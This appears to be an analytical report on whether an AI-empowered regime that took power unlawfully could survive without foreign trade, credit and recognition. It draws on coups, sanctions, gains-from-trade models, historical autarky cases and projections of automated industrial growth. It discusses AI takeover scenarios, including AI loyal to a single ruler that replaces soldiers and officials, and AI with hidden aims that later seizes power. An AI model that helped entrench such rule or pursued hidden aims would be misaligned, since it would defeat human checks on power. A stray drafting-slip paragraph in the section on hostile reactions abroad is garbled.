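# Whether an AI-empowered regime could dispense with foreign trade, finance and recognition

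## Why have regimes that seize power needed the outside world?

*Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011) defines a coup attempt as an illegal and open move by soldiers or other members of the state's elite to unseat the chief executive. It counts an attempt as successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. Such attempts are common. *Coups and Other Irregular Leadership Changes* (Council on Foreign Relations) counts more than 490 since 1950, failed and successful, and *Why African Publics Turn to Military Coups* (Yekple and Mitkov, 2026) counts eleven coups in Africa alone between 2020 and 2025.

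A few battalions can hold a capital for a week, but holding a country for years has also taken fuel, spare parts, credit, and other governments willing to deal with the new rulers. Much of this comes from abroad, and the states that supply it can threaten to stop.

Advanced artificial intelligence raises the question of whether a ruler could escape that threat. An AI-empowered regime is a government that relies on AI for much of its production, administration and coercion. Here the term refers mainly to governments that took or kept power unlawfully. A regime's compute is the chips and data centres it uses to train and run that AI. An autarky is an economy that does not trade with other countries. Recognition is other states' acceptance that a government legally represents its country.

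Powell and Thyne leave out self-coups, in which a sitting leader takes powers the constitution does not give, because they don't unseat the chief executive. Yet a president who refuses to leave office is a likely founder of an AI-empowered regime. Such a president has an advantage over an officer who seizes power, because foreign ambassadors and banks already deal with the president's office. The record of ordinary coups therefore probably overstates how vulnerable this kind of leader would be to foreign pressure.

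### Goods, money and legal standing

After a coup in Niger in 2023, outsiders withheld nearly everything they could from the country. On 26 July, General Abdourahamane Tiani and other officers overthrew the elected president, Mohamed Bazoum. The Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS) responded with the harshest sanctions it had imposed until then.

Niger lost access to goods first. According to PBS's *Many in Niger are suffering under coup-related sanctions*, neighbours shut their borders and Niger lost more than 70 percent of its electricity, which Nigeria had supplied. One resident told the broadcaster that school supplies had doubled in price. Electricity is an example of flow dependence, in which a country needs a continuous supply and feels the loss within hours. Stock dependence is less severe because a country that has already bought a solar panel, for example, can use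 it for decades after the seller turns hostile. The border closures also hurt exports. Niger had expected to start exporting large amounts of oil through a new pipeline at the end of 2023, but according to a World Bank brief, the sanctions and closed borders delayed this.

The regional bodies also froze the Nigerien state's assets in the regional central bank and in commercial banks, and suspended help from the regional development banks, TRT World reported. The central bank cancelled a $51 million bond sale, in a year when Niger had planned to raise $834 million on the regional market. Because Niger shares its currency and central bank with its neighbours, the junta could not print money to replace what it had lost. Donors also stopped paying. By early October Niger had received $82 million of an expected $625 million in development aid, according to *Coup aftermath leaves Niger economy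 in tatters*, an AFP report in The Guardian Nigeria, and the junta cut that year's budget by 40 percent. ADF Magazine's *Niger struggles for normality under military rule* (2024) reported that by February 2024 the state was in default on nearly $520 million.

The need for legal standing is harder to see because a regime feels its loss mostly through trade and finance. A foreign bank needs to know who can sign for the state's account, and a lender needs to know that the person signing can bind the country to repay. If other states refuse to accept the new rulers as the government, both have a reason to wait, and the rulers may be unable to draw on the treasury's deposits even after they have taken over the treasury building.

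The sanctions on Niger lasted seven months. The World Bank (2024) estimated that outside finance worth 7.5 percent of the country's GDP never arrived in 2023, and that the economy grew by 2.0 percent, against a forecast of 6.9 percent. Because the population was growing fast, GDP per head fell by 1.7 percent. This was a heavy loss for one of the poorest countries, but the junta did not fall. The Bank credited informal trade, which sanctions barely affect, Niger's own oil and refinery, and the authorities' decisions to raise local power generation and keep paying public-sector salaries.

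ECOWAS lifted its sanctions in February 2024, but Niger's junta left the bloc anyway, together with the military governments of Mali and Burkina Faso. *Three Juntas Left West Africa's Club and Built Their Own* (Diarra, 2026) describes the alliance the three have since formed, which has its own parliament, passport and joint force. Human Rights Watch concluded in July 2026 that the junta had entrenched its rule (allAfrica, *Niger*, 2026). Niger's rulers outlasted one group of foreign suppliers and lenders, but they went on using others. In 2026 the country was carrying out reforms under an IMF lending programme and had promised to clear its external arrears by the end of the year.

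On 29 August 2026, soldiers fought forces loyal to the junta across the capital for several hours in an apparent attempt to take power. Salah Ben Hammou, in allAfrica's *Le coup d'État manqué au pays rappelle aux dirigeants militaires leurs promesses* (2026), called it the regime's greatest challenge since 2023.

### Do hostile reactions abroad shorten a regime's life?

Niger is one case, and perhaps a lucky one. In *Even Generals Need Friends*, Thyne, Powell and colleagues (2018) looked for a general pattern. They expected hostile reactions to a coup, at home and abroad, to shorten the new leader's time in office. They measured those reactions with events data, which log what governments and other actors do day by day, and used newly coded records of leaders to measure how long each coup-born government lasted. They also tested whether the effect depended on how consistent the reactions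 were, on the Cold War, and on relations before the coup.

They found that international responses strongly affected how long leaders stayed in power, especially when the response came from a strong actor. They also found tentative evidence that the reactions of individual states mattered most during the Cold War, and those of international organisations after it.

I would not be the right word for a verdict here, but the result calls for some care.

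[Drafting slip: please delete the one-sentence paragraph above, which begins "I would not be". The section continues here.]

Governments may condemn a junta more freely when it already looks shaky, in which case part of the apparent effect of condemnation only reflects their good judgement about who will fall. Hostile reactions also range from stern communiqués to trade bans, so the finding doesn't show whether the loss of goods, money or standing mattered.

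Langer's *Western Sanctions and Coups d'État* uses data from 1972 to 2013 and finds that Western sanctions initially raised the likelihood of a coup in the target country by more than 4 percentage points, an effect that faded with time. After the Cold War, the increase was 1.7 points for all coups and 2.1 for successful ones. The effect was strongest in non-democracies, particularly those built around one person. The sample includes sanctioned states of every sort, so it is limited evidence about coup-born governments in particular. It does suggest that sanctions endanger rulers indirectly, by making insiders more likely to attempt a coup.

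Leverage also depends on whether outsiders choose to use it. In *Coups and Democracy*, Marinov and Goemans found that most successful coups before 1991 installed durable rule, while most later ones were followed by competitive elections. Those elections came soonest in the countries most dependent on Western aid. In *Electoral Reversals*, a draft covering more than 200 coups between 1960 and 2001, the link between aid and elections appeared only after the Cold War. Countries depended on aid before 1991 too, but on Marinov and Goemans's account, the pressure that came with it changed.

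Outside pressure on coup leaders can backfire. Thyne and Hitch argue in *Democratic versus Authoritarian Coups* that coup leaders whom outsiders condemn tend to turn authoritarian to survive. Guinea's president, Mamadi Doumbouya, told an ECOWAS summit in July 2026 that sanctions were no solution to military regimes (Kossonou, 2026, *Cédéao : Mamadi Doumbouya estime que «les sanctions ne sont pas la solution»*), though he has an interest in saying so because he took power in a coup in 2021.

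### Replacing the people a ruler needs

If foreign pressure works largely through soldiers, officials and workers, its effect depends heavily on whether a ruler still needs them. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that AI might one day remove that need. Today even a dictator depends on soldiers to apply force, civil servants to carry out orders and a broad workforce to keep the economy going. Their ability to refuse spreads power through society. AI systems that could do the same jobs and were loyal to a single person would remove this check. Strikes would lose their force because the machines would keep working. The ruler could even replace the allies who had helped with the coup.

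Governments that rely on oil revenue tend to be less accountable to their citizens, because they do not need to tax them. A government that drew most of its income from AI companies might become less accountable for the same reason.

The argument concerns AI far more capable than anything that existed in April 2025: systems that surpass top human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategy and public administration, and can control robots good enough to replace soldiers and manual labourers. Davidson and colleagues use an estimate that the largest AI company will command about 10²³ computing operations per second by 2030. Estimates for the human brain run from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. If AI matched the brain's efficiency, the company could run between a million and ten billion copies. The researchers think the upper end more plausible, but a million workers would be too few to staff a large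 economy. The AI workforce would also need chips to run on, and the estimate assumes the equivalent of 100 million H100s, a high-end Nvidia chip.

A further assumption is that the AI would be loyal to the ruler. Davidson and colleagues accept that a ruler might unwittingly rely on AI with hidden aims, and that such systems could later take power themselves.

Their account deals mainly with a ruler's dependence on people at home. They note that outsiders could prevent coup leaders who controlled only one state from making their rule permanent. They also raise the opposite possibility, that a leading AI power might come to dominate everyone else. This report concerns the question between these two, which is whether AI, if it could replace the soldiers, officials and workers on whom a ruler depends, could also replace suppliers, lenders and governments abroad.

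An AI-empowered regime might still need the outside world even if it no longer needed soldiers and clerks, whose labour AI can replace. Foreign suppliers provide labour too, but they also sell ores, fuel and machines that very few firms know how to build. Lenders give the regime a claim on what other people produce, and foreign governments grant recognition, which the regime cannot produce itself.

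AI might protect a ruler even if it didn't replace a single import. Niger's junta kept paying salaries through the sanctions, presumably to keep its soldiers and officials content. A regime whose guards and clerks were machines would have fewer people to satisfy, so sanctions could impoverish the country without endangering the ruler. But that regime would have to replace failed chips, which are much harder to produce locally than food for soldiers.

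### Three standards and three kinds of country

Whether a regime can do without the outside world depends on its goal. The easiest goal is staying in power, however poor the country becomes, and Niger's junta achieved it. Upkeep is harder, because the regime must keep its AI and industry running at today's level and replace every worn-out part. Keeping pace is the hardest, because the regime must grow as fast as rivals that still trade with one another.

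A government can meet the first standard for decades while failing the other two. For an AI-empowered regime, though, the first two are linked. A regime whose police and army run on AI has to maintain its data centres or it could lose power, while a dictator with human soldiers can let them decay.

The answer also depends on the country. The United States is the clearest example of a state with frontier AI firms, which build the most capable systems. Davidson and colleagues name China as a possible future leader. A large industrial state without such firms, such as Japan, has factories, engineers and power stations but must get its best AI from abroad. A small state that rents its AI from a foreign company is even more vulnerable because the company or its home government can end the service.

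No AI-empowered regime exists yet, so all the evidence is indirect. It comes from sanctioned states, economic models of trade, the supply chains behind chips and energy, and forecasts of AI's future capabilities. The record of past coups is least informative about the country where the question matters most, because it comes largely from poorer states that had no AI industry, many of which relied on foreign aid.

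## What does it cost a country to stop trading?

Economists usually answer with a formula that needs only two numbers. One is the share of a country's spending that goes to domestic goods, written λ. The other is the trade elasticity, ε, which measures how readily buyers switch between foreign and domestic goods when prices change. If ε is 5, a 1 percent rise in the relative price of foreign goods reduces spending on them, relative to spending on domestic goods, by about 5 percent. A country that moved from its present level of trade to autarky would lose this share of its real income:

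loss = 1 − λ^(1/ε)

Costinot and Rodríguez-Clare (2018), in *The US Gains from Trade*, explain the formula by comparing imports with a new product. An economist can work out what a new breakfast cereal is worth to shoppers by imagining its price rising until nobody buys it, and adding up the shoppers' losses. Autarky is like raising the price of every import in this way at once. If a country spends 8 percent of its income on foreign goods and their price rises by 1 percent, it loses about 0.08 percent of its real income. As the price keeps rising, buyers switch to domestic goods, so each further rise reduces real income by less. The losses add up to −ln(λ)/ε, and converting that logarithm into a share of income gives the formula.

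About 8 percent of all spending in the United States, by firms as well as households, goes to imports, so λ is 0.92. The median estimate of ε in the research that Costinot and Rodríguez-Clare draw on is 5, which implies a loss of 1.7 percent of real income. Belgium spends more than 30 percent on imports and would lose 7.7 percent. A country that spent half its money on imports would lose about 13 percent. The table gives the loss for other combinations of import share and ε.

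| Share of spending on domestic goods (λ) | ε = 1 | ε = 2 | ε = 5 | ε = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.92 | 8.0 | 4.1 | 1.7 | 0.7 |
| 0.70 | 30.0 | 16.3 | 6.9 | 2.9 |
| 0.50 | 50.0 | 29.3 | 12.9 | 5.6 |

Costinot and Rodríguez-Clare review estimates of the loss for the United States that range from 2 to 8 percent of GDP. Part of that range comes from how economists count imports. A car built in Ohio with a German transmission looks like a domestic good, although part of its price pays German workers. Counting such foreign content raises the American import share from about 8 to 11.4 percent, which alone raises the loss to 2.4 percent if ε is 5. The structure of the model matters more. With 2008 data, a model that treats the whole economy as one industry gives a loss of 1.8 percent, and a model with many industries gives 4.4 percent. Adding intermediate goods, which firms buy to make other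 goods, raises the loss to 8.3 percent.

Even a loss of 8 percent is only a deep recession, and governments survive deep recessions. If the formula captured the full effect of ending trade, a regime in a large, rich country could stop trading immediately and stay in power without AI.

There is good reason to distrust the formula when all imports stop, though, because economists estimate ε mostly from how buyers switch between foreign suppliers when tariffs or freight costs change slightly. Costinot and Rodríguez-Clare concede that demand may be much less elastic when imports stop entirely. They also note that a sudden closure costs more at first, because workers and machines take time to move into new industries, and that the models behind the higher figures do not explicitly account for natural resources. NBER's *How Large Are the U.S. Economy's Gains from Trade?* (2018) illustrates the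 problem with wheat, which both American and foreign farmers grow, and minerals mined only abroad.

### Inputs with no quick substitute

A single elasticity for the whole economy hides the goods whose loss would hurt most. The exponent in the formula is 1/ε. *Why Trade Matters After All* (Ossa 2012) shows that when industries differ, the right exponent is an average of 1/ε across industries, which can be far larger than one divided by the average ε.

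Suppose a country splits its spending equally between two industries and imports 20 percent of what it buys in each. The elasticity ε is 9.5 in one industry and 0.5 in the other. The average elasticity is 5, so the simple formula gives a loss of 4.4 percent. But the average of the two inverses, 1/ε, is about 1.05, and using that as the exponent gives a loss of 21 percent. Almost all of that loss comes from the industry whose imports are hard to replace.

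Ossa estimated elasticities for 251 traded industries and applied them to the world's 49 largest economies, plus a group for all the others, in 2007. Trade raised the median country's income 16.9 percent above its autarky level when all industries shared one elasticity, and 55.9 percent when each industry had its own. As a share of present income, as in the formula above, the median loss from autarky rises from about 14 percent to about 36 percent. On average, a tenth of industries accounted for roughly 90 percent of the gains, measured in logarithms.

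The size of the result depends on how finely one divides the economy. When Ossa grouped the same data into 28 broad industries, the median gain from trade fell to 35.2 percent, or a loss of about 26 percent of present income if trade stopped. The elasticities measure how willingly buyers swap one country's version of a good for another's, not how much else stops when the good runs out. Lace, embroidery and ribbons have the lowest elasticity, while the category that includes diodes and transistors sits near the middle, even though a country can live without foreign lace and a data centre cannot run without transistors.

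To study what else stops, economists use input-output tables, the official accounts of what each industry buys from every other industry. Ossa used them too, but assumed for convenience that each industry spends a fixed share of its costs on each input, which means a firm short of one input can fairly easily use more of another instead. Baqaee and Farhi (2019), in *Networks, Barriers, and Trade*, instead allowed inputs to be complements, meaning that a firm needs them together. They estimated the gains from trade for the United States at 4.5 percent without intermediate goods, 9 percent with fixed cost shares, and 13 percent with realistic complements. For Mexico, which trades far more, the estimates were 11, 16 and 44.5 percent.

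Baqaee and Farhi build on a theorem that explains why people so often misjudge critical inputs. In a closed economy without distortions, the damage from a small disruption depends only on the affected producer's sales relative to GDP. By that measure, an input that makes up 1 percent of the economy matters little. But when the disruption is large, the input's share of spending changes as it becomes scarce, and a cheap input can become very expensive.

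### Germany without Russian gas

In early 2022 Germany bought about 55 percent of its natural gas from Russia, and its industrialists were sure they could not do without it. In March the head of the chemicals company BASF asked whether the country wanted to destroy its entire economy. Moll, Schularick and Zachmann (2023) took part in the debate that followed and look back on it in *The Power of Substitution*. With several colleagues, they had forecast that a cut-off would reduce output by 1 to 3 percent in the first year. Studies financed by trade unions and business associations forecast 6 to 12 percent. Official forecasts covered much of the same range. An IMF table lists a European Central Bank forecast of 0.7 percent for a loss of 10 percent of the gas, and an April 2022 forecast of 5 percent from Germany's Bundesbank for a loss of 40 percent.

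The two camps disagreed about the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily an economy can replace gas with other inputs. Moll and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model in which a country produces its output from gas and other inputs, and gas accounts for 1 percent of costs. If the elasticity is zero, meaning no substitution is possible, a 20 percent cut in gas reduces output by 20 percent, because a fifth of the country's workers and machines have nothing to work with. If the elasticity is 1, output falls by only 0.2 percent. At 0.05, which is still close to zero, output falls by 2.7 percent.

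An economy can have some flexibility even when its factories have none, partly because customers can switch suppliers. A glassworks may be unable to melt glass without gas, but a bottler can buy glass from a plant that burns oil, or from another country. Some factories can also convert if they have time, as one German firm did when it switched its melting furnaces from gas to fuel oil over some months.

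Russia reduced gas deliveries to Germany through its main pipeline from June 2022 and stopped them at the end of August. German GDP still grew by 1.9 percent that year, although it shrank by 0.4 percent in the last quarter and then stagnated. Industry used 26 percent less gas than in earlier years, and households used 17 percent less. Output in energy-intensive industries such as chemicals and glass fell by nearly 20 percent, but other industries barely slowed, so the losses did not spread from one industry to the next as feared.

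Moll and colleagues also give a rule of thumb that works for other inputs. The loss is roughly the logarithmic fall in imports of the input, multiplied by the average of its shares of national spending before and after the fall. Gas imports made up about 1.2 percent of German spending. If a 30 percent cut quadrupled that share, the average would be 3 percent and the loss about 1 percent. The share did rise to around four times its old level.

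Krebs and Weber (2024), in *Can Price Controls Be Optimal?*, dispute that Germany got off lightly. They put the one-year loss from the energy crisis at 4 percent of GDP, about as bad as the 2008 financial crisis, and found that output at the start of 2024 was still 7 percent below its pre-pandemic trend. They reasonably count the pandemic recovery that Germany should have had and didn't, but their 4 percent covers the whole energy crisis, including price rises that a country with no Russian contracts would also have suffered. The figure is a little above the top of the optimists' range and well below the 12 percent that some, including Krebs, had predicted. Krebs and Weber reply that Germany avoided the worst case, an actual gas shortage, because the government bought gas abroad at any price.

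Germany's case is limited evidence about autarky because Germany could buy more from other countries, which a closed economy could not do. The lost Russian gas equalled 41 percent of Germany's earlier consumption, and extra imports from Norway, the United States and elsewhere replaced 33 of those 41 percentage points. Firms also bought more of their energy-intensive goods, such as aluminium and plastics, from foreign producers who still had cheap energy.

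In the simple model, with gas at 1 percent of costs and an elasticity of substitution of 0.05, a 20 percent shortfall in gas reduces output by 2.7 percent, a 50 percent shortfall by 36 percent, and an 80 percent shortfall by about three quarters. A little flexibility can therefore absorb a moderate shortage but barely helps in a severe one. In reality the elasticity would rise with time, so these figures best describe the first months. Hassan (2023), in *Discussion of The Power of Substitution*, adds that the optimistic forecasts assumed that price signals and incentives stayed in place. A regime that froze prices to keep its public quiet would lose some of the adjustment that protected Germany.

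### The American embargo of 1807

No modern economy has closed itself off completely, but the United States came close two centuries ago. Britain and France were at war and were seizing neutral ships. In December 1807, at President Thomas Jefferson's request, Congress banned American ships from sailing to foreign ports, hoping that the loss of trade would make Britain relent.

*The Welfare Cost of Autarky* (Irwin, 2005) uses monthly prices to estimate what the American trade embargo of 1807–09 cost the country. Exports of American goods fell from $49 million in 1807 to $9 million in 1808, and imports for domestic use fell by nearly half. Cotton, flour, tobacco and rice piled up at home and lost 27 percent of their value in six months, while imported goods rose in price by about a third. The best estimate of the loss is 5 percent of national income, within a range of 4.2 to 5.5 percent depending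 on how far producers and consumers adapted. An earlier draft (Irwin, 2001) put the loss at 8 percent, which shows how much such estimates depend on limited data.

The embargo allows a rough check on the formula. Imports were 12.5 percent of national income, so the formula gives a loss of 5 percent if ε is about 2.6, half the modern median. Some trade continued, so complete closure would have caused a larger loss, and the true ε was probably even lower. A low ε fits the idea that substitution is hard in the short run. Nearly half of American imports were goods such as sugar, coffee, tea and wine, which farmers on the East Coast could not easily produce. Manufacturers around Philadelphia began to make more carpets, glass and chemicals, but these gains were small compared with the collapse in shipbuilding and flour milling.

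Political support for the embargo gave out before the economy did. The House of Representatives had backed the embargo by 82 votes to 45. In February 1809, with New Englanders talking of secession, the House voted 82 to 33 against keeping it. Congress repealed it the next month, although Britain had not changed its policy.

Jefferson's party stayed in power by abandoning the embargo. The country came close to maintaining its output, which fell by 5.8 percent on one estimate, but it clearly produced less than it would have under open trade. A ruler who did not need merchants' votes, or their willingness to obey customs officers, could have continued the embargo for much longer with the same loss of output. AI-run administration and policing might put a ruler in that position.

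### Synthetic fuel in Nazi Germany

Nazi Germany tried to replace one critical import, oil. Its military had learned from the First World War, when a shortage of oil was one of the main causes of defeat, according to Krammer, a historian of the synthetic fuel programme. Germany had little oil but plenty of coal, and German chemists had found two ways to turn coal into liquid fuel. In hydrogenation, coal reacts with hydrogen under high pressure. The Fischer-Tropsch process turns coal into gas and then builds liquid fuel from the gas. German companies had built twelve hydrogenation plants and nine Fischer-Tropsch plants by the end of the war, according to Stranges's *Germany's Synthetic Fuel Industry 1927-45*. The hydrogenation plants mattered much more because only they produced high-quality gasoline for aircraft.

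For some years, Germany's synthetic fuel industry kept an air force flying that could not have flown on German crude. It produced 316,000 tons of fuel a month at its peak, but it never made the country self-sufficient. 429 Squadron's *The Oil Objective of Bomber Command*, a short history on a site about the Canadian bomber unit, notes that Germany also drew on Romanian and Hungarian oil from 1941, and that by 1942 supply was falling behind consumption. Benito Mussolini's Italy also aimed at autarky but had fewer resources. Mussolini admitted in 1934 that Italy would "have to import liquid combustibles" (Van Dyk, 2025, *'America First' trade policy is pushing economic self-sufficiency*).

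From May 1944 Allied bombers attacked Germany's synthetic fuel plants. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The USSBS' Eye on Europe*, drawing on the American survey of the bombing, reports that synthetic fuel output fell to 107,000 tons in June and 17,000 tons in September, and that aviation fuel fell from 175,000 tons in April to 5,000 tons in September. Tanks and trucks ran short of gasoline, and the air force cut back its pilot training, according to Air University's *WWII Allied 'Oil Plan' devastates German POL production*.

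The regime therefore met the standard of upkeep for this one input, with help from its allies, until the spring of 1944, but it did not keep pace with enemies who had far more oil. It stayed in power until foreign armies destroyed it, and the loss of fuel hastened its defeat.

Germany could make fuel from coal because hydrogenation was already a known process when it needed the fuel, and it had its own coal. An AI-empowered regime that lacked either a known process or the raw materials might not be able to replace an import, even with determination and money. Making its own fuel also left Germany dependent on about two dozen large industrial sites instead of foreign sellers, and its enemies could find out where those sites were. A regime with a handful of chip factories and data centres would have the same weakness in wartime.

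### North Korea from 2020

North Korea closed its borders in January 2020 to keep out the coronavirus and enforced the closure more strictly than foreign governments had ever enforced sanctions against it. China is its largest trading partner, and Van Dyk lists plastics, soybean oil, rubber tyres and packaged medicines among its main imports from China. Chinese customs figures show that trade between the two countries fell by almost nine tenths, from about $2.8 billion in 2019 to about $320 million in 2021.

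South Korea's central bank, which makes the most widely used estimates, estimated that North Korea's economy shrank by 4.5 percent in 2020 and by a fraction of a percent in each of the next two years. The 2020 figure is only a rough guide, because outsiders can observe very little of that economy and bad weather also contributed to the decline. Still, it is similar in size to the American loss in 1808. In both countries, most people worked the land or made simple goods, and a near-total loss of trade reduced output by about a twentieth.

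A low figure like this can understate the cost of ending trade. Years of sanctions had already reduced North Korea's trade, so it had less left to lose, and the baseline already included the poverty that came with isolation. The closure was also incomplete. North Korea gave up almost all other trade, but outside analysts believe that China kept sending it crude oil, the import it could least replace, through a pipeline in shipments that do not appear in China's customs figures.

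Kim Jong Un's government stayed in power without visible difficulty, and in 2022 it tested more missiles than in any earlier year. It had more trouble maintaining the economy. Freight trains from China resumed in January 2022, well before the country readmitted its own citizens from abroad, which suggests that factories and farms needed imported parts and fertiliser. The country never had a prospect of keeping pace with other economies. North Korea is the best evidence that a regime can survive near-autarky if it controls its people closely enough, but its experience gives little reason to think such a regime could keep an advanced industry going.

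### Russia since 2022

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the United States, the European Union, Japan and others stopped selling it advanced technology, froze a large part of its central bank's reserves, and gradually stopped buying most of its oil and gas. In April the IMF expected the Russian economy to shrink by 8.5 percent that year. It shrank by 1 to 2 percent, then grew by around 4 percent in 2023, and much of that growth came from war production.

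Russia managed this by changing partners. Its trade with China rose from about $147 billion in 2021 to $240 billion in 2023. India, which had bought hardly any Russian crude before the war, took more than a third of its oil imports from Russia in 2023. Germany lost a major gas supplier and Russia lost a major customer, but both found replacements, so neither case shows what happens to a country with no trading partners left.

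The effects were uneven, which is consistent with Ossa's argument about critical industries. Russian car production fell by about two thirds in 2022 because the factories relied on foreign components, and the country's largest carmaker sold some new Ladas without airbags or anti-lock brakes. Making simpler cars is a real form of substitution, but national accounts measure it badly.

Chips were the hardest case. Russian firms had designed their own processors, but the Taiwanese company TSMC made the most advanced ones, and it stopped supplying them. Russia then bought ordinary chips through traders in China, Hong Kong, Turkey and the Gulf. Researchers at the Kyiv School of Economics estimated that Russia's imports of goods with battlefield uses, including chips, were only about 10 percent lower in the first ten months of 2023 than before the sanctions. Those imports were enough for missiles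 and drones, which need small numbers of chips, mostly older ones, that can be carried in a suitcase. Training a leading AI model takes tens of thousands of the newest processors, along with spares and technical support, which smugglers can't easily supply on a regular schedule.

In the first years of sanctions, Russia's government stayed in power and broadly kept the country running, although with higher prices and worse cars and planes. Measured by GDP, Russia even kept pace for a while with the countries that had cut it off, but it fell further behind them in advanced chips and AI.

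### How AI could change the sum

AI could reduce the loss from autarky by raising ε. If automated factories and AI engineers could quickly copy a foreign product, or redesign a machine to do without a foreign part, domestic goods would become closer substitutes for imports. Raising ε from 5 to 10 halves the American loss, from 1.7 to about 0.8 percent. For a country that buys half its goods abroad, the loss would fall from 13 to under 7 percent. AI might also speed up the adjustment. In Germany the painful period came before firms had adapted, and thousands of copies of an AI engineer, working around the clock, might shorten it. How far AI could raise ε depends on what automated factories can produce, which the formula does not measure.

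AI could also raise the cost, because an economy that runs on AI needs a few inputs that very few producers make. In the model that Moll and colleagues used for gas, losing a fifth of an input that accounts for 1 percent of costs and is very hard to replace causes a loss of 2.7 percent. If the input came to account for 10 percent of costs, the same shortfall would cause a loss of about 10 percent. Advanced chips could take up a growing share of costs in this way as machines took over work from people. The comparison with gas is too harsh in one respect, because installed chips would keep working after imports stopped. The loss would arrive over several years, as those chips wore out or fell behind those of rivals.

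The two effects could easily occur together, and under Ossa's averaging the second can outweigh the first. Take the American case, with 8 percent of spending on imports and an elasticity of 5 in every industry. Suppose AI doubles the elasticity to 10 in industries that make up nine tenths of the economy, but it falls to 0.5 in the remaining tenth, which supplies the AI itself. The average elasticity rises to about 9, but the loss from autarky also rises, from 1.7 to 2.4 percent.

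## Could automated factories make what a country now imports?

The best case that automated factories could replace a country's imports rests on a calculation by Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving. In *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), Binder calculates that if machines did all the work in a country that traded with nobody, output could double about once a year, even with the production methods of 2017. Such a country would seem to have little need of imports, though Binder was studying growth and assumed no trade only to simplify the calculation.

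Economies grow slowly today partly because nobody can manufacture workers, and a new factory is of little use without people to staff it. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), a shorter account of the same work, Binder notes that people consume about four fifths of what the economy produces, and that most of the rest only replaces worn-out equipment. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do human work at a competitive cost, would remove the shortage of workers, because robots could staff the new factories and the factories could build more robots.

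### How fast could an automated economy copy itself?

Binder uses the 2017 US input-output tables, which cover 398 industries, to calculate how many dollars of steel, electricity or trucking go into a dollar of each industry's output. Government accounts of fixed assets give the value of the buildings and machines that each industry needs per dollar of output, and how fast they wear out. Equipment typically loses 10 to 20 percent of its value a year, and buildings 2 to 4 percent.

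A one-product economy shows how to calculate a growth rate from such figures. Suppose factories worth $100 produce $100 of goods a year. Production uses up $40 of those goods as inputs, and repairs take another $10. If nobody consumes anything, the remaining $50 of goods can go into new factories, so the economy grows at a rate of 0.5 a year. Each new factory adds to output at once, so growth compounds continuously and output doubles in about 1.4 years.

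With 398 industries, the same balance has to hold for every product at the same time:

output = inputs used up + replacement of worn-out capital + g × capital stock

Binder finds the largest growth rate, g, that satisfies this, and the mix of industries that achieves it. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out the method in the 1930s. If labour cost nothing and plants kept today's hours, g would be 0.61 and the economy would double in 1.1 years.

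Machine labour costs money, so Binder adds robots and compute as two more industries. A robot body costs $30,000 and, working around the clock, replaces about four people on normal hours. A server with eight AI chips costs $425,000, including its share of the data centre, and replaces about 130 people. The figure of 130 depends on an estimate of the human brain's computing power, for which plausible values span a factor of 10,000. Even if robots cost ten times as much and each job took ten times as much compute, the economy would still double in 2.1 years at today's hours.

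The table shows the doubling time in years as Binder adds one complication after another. Under wartime hours, plants run day and night, with pauses for maintenance.

| Complication added | Today's hours | Wartime hours | Every hour of the week |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (free labour) | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Cost of robots and compute | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Costlier mining and energy | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
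| Delays in building and installation | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Ordinary consumption | 3.0 | 2.2 | 1.2 |

Binder expects a robot economy to fall between the last two columns, which gives a doubling time of roughly one year, or about two years once people consume part of the output. A ruler who did not need public consent could hold consumption down and keep the doubling time closer to one year.

One of the standard objections to explosive growth is weaker for a state-directed economy. In discussing earlier growth models, *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, argued that if the owners of capital spent all their income on more capital, production would outrun consumption and profits would collapse. This is a difficulty for a market economy, but a government that orders power stations and weapons directly has less need of customers.

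Binder repeated the free-labour calculation for 18 rich countries, using coarser tables with 45 industries. He set aside Ireland and the United Kingdom, whose figures look unreliable. Among the others, the growth rate runs from 0.39 in Germany to 0.68 in France and averages 0.54, the same as the American figure on these tables, so the result doesn't depend on a peculiarity of American industry. But the growth rate doesn't measure a country's ability to manage alone. Belgium's rate is 0.64, well above that of the United States, although Belgium spends nearly four times as large a share of its money on imports.

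No country starts with the right mix of industries. In the economy that would grow fastest, machinery makes up 17 percent of output, compared with 1 percent in the United States today, and metals' share is eleven times what it is now. To study the shift to that mix, Binder used a simpler table with 71 industries. Electricity generation would double in about four years and again in another two, while the number of robots would rise from almost none to tens of millions within a few years. The model assumes that existing foreign trade continues and that only the additional output has to be produced at home, so a regime that lost its trade on the first day would have a harder start.

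If an economy could grow this fast behind closed borders, the losses from autarky in the previous section would look small. An economy that doubled every year would make up Ossa's median loss, about 36 percent of income, in about eight months, and a loss of half its income in a year. This assumes the factories can keep copying themselves without the missing imports. If they can't, the country also loses some or all of its growth.

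All of this assumes full automation. Someone who reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder, commented that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but give very little indication of how likely it is. Binder more or less agrees, writing that economists who predict slow growth are implicitly predicting that full automation won't happen, and that they may be right.

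### From AI supervisors to robot factories

*The Industrial Explosion* (2025) describes three stages through which automated factories might come to make what a country now imports. Davidson and Hadshar, who also co-wrote *AI-Enabled Coups*, published the note as rough work through the research group Forethought.

At first, AI directs human workers. A worker might wear a phone whose camera lets an AI system watch the job and give advice, while other systems reorganise the factory. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that physical output could double because workers do their jobs better, triple because firms are better run, and double again because office workers who lose their jobs to AI move into manual work. They put the combined increase at about tenfold.

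A tenfold increase is a high estimate. Well-run firms may owe part of their lead to better workers, in which case multiplying the two gains counts some of the benefit twice. Making ten times as much would also take far more materials and machines. This stage would appeal to a regime under sanctions because it needs hardly any robots, but it still needs workers, who can strike.

In the second stage, robots replace those workers and build more robots. Davidson and Hadshar estimate in two ways that the first doubling would take about a year. In 2022, American manufacturing produced value equal to about half the worth of its physical capital, which suggests a doubling in two years, or less if AI ran the plants better. Alternatively, a humanoid robot that cost $100,000 and did $240,000 of work a year would pay for itself in five months, but building new factories, and building them quickly, would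 lengthen that. The most recent doubling of the world's robots took six years.

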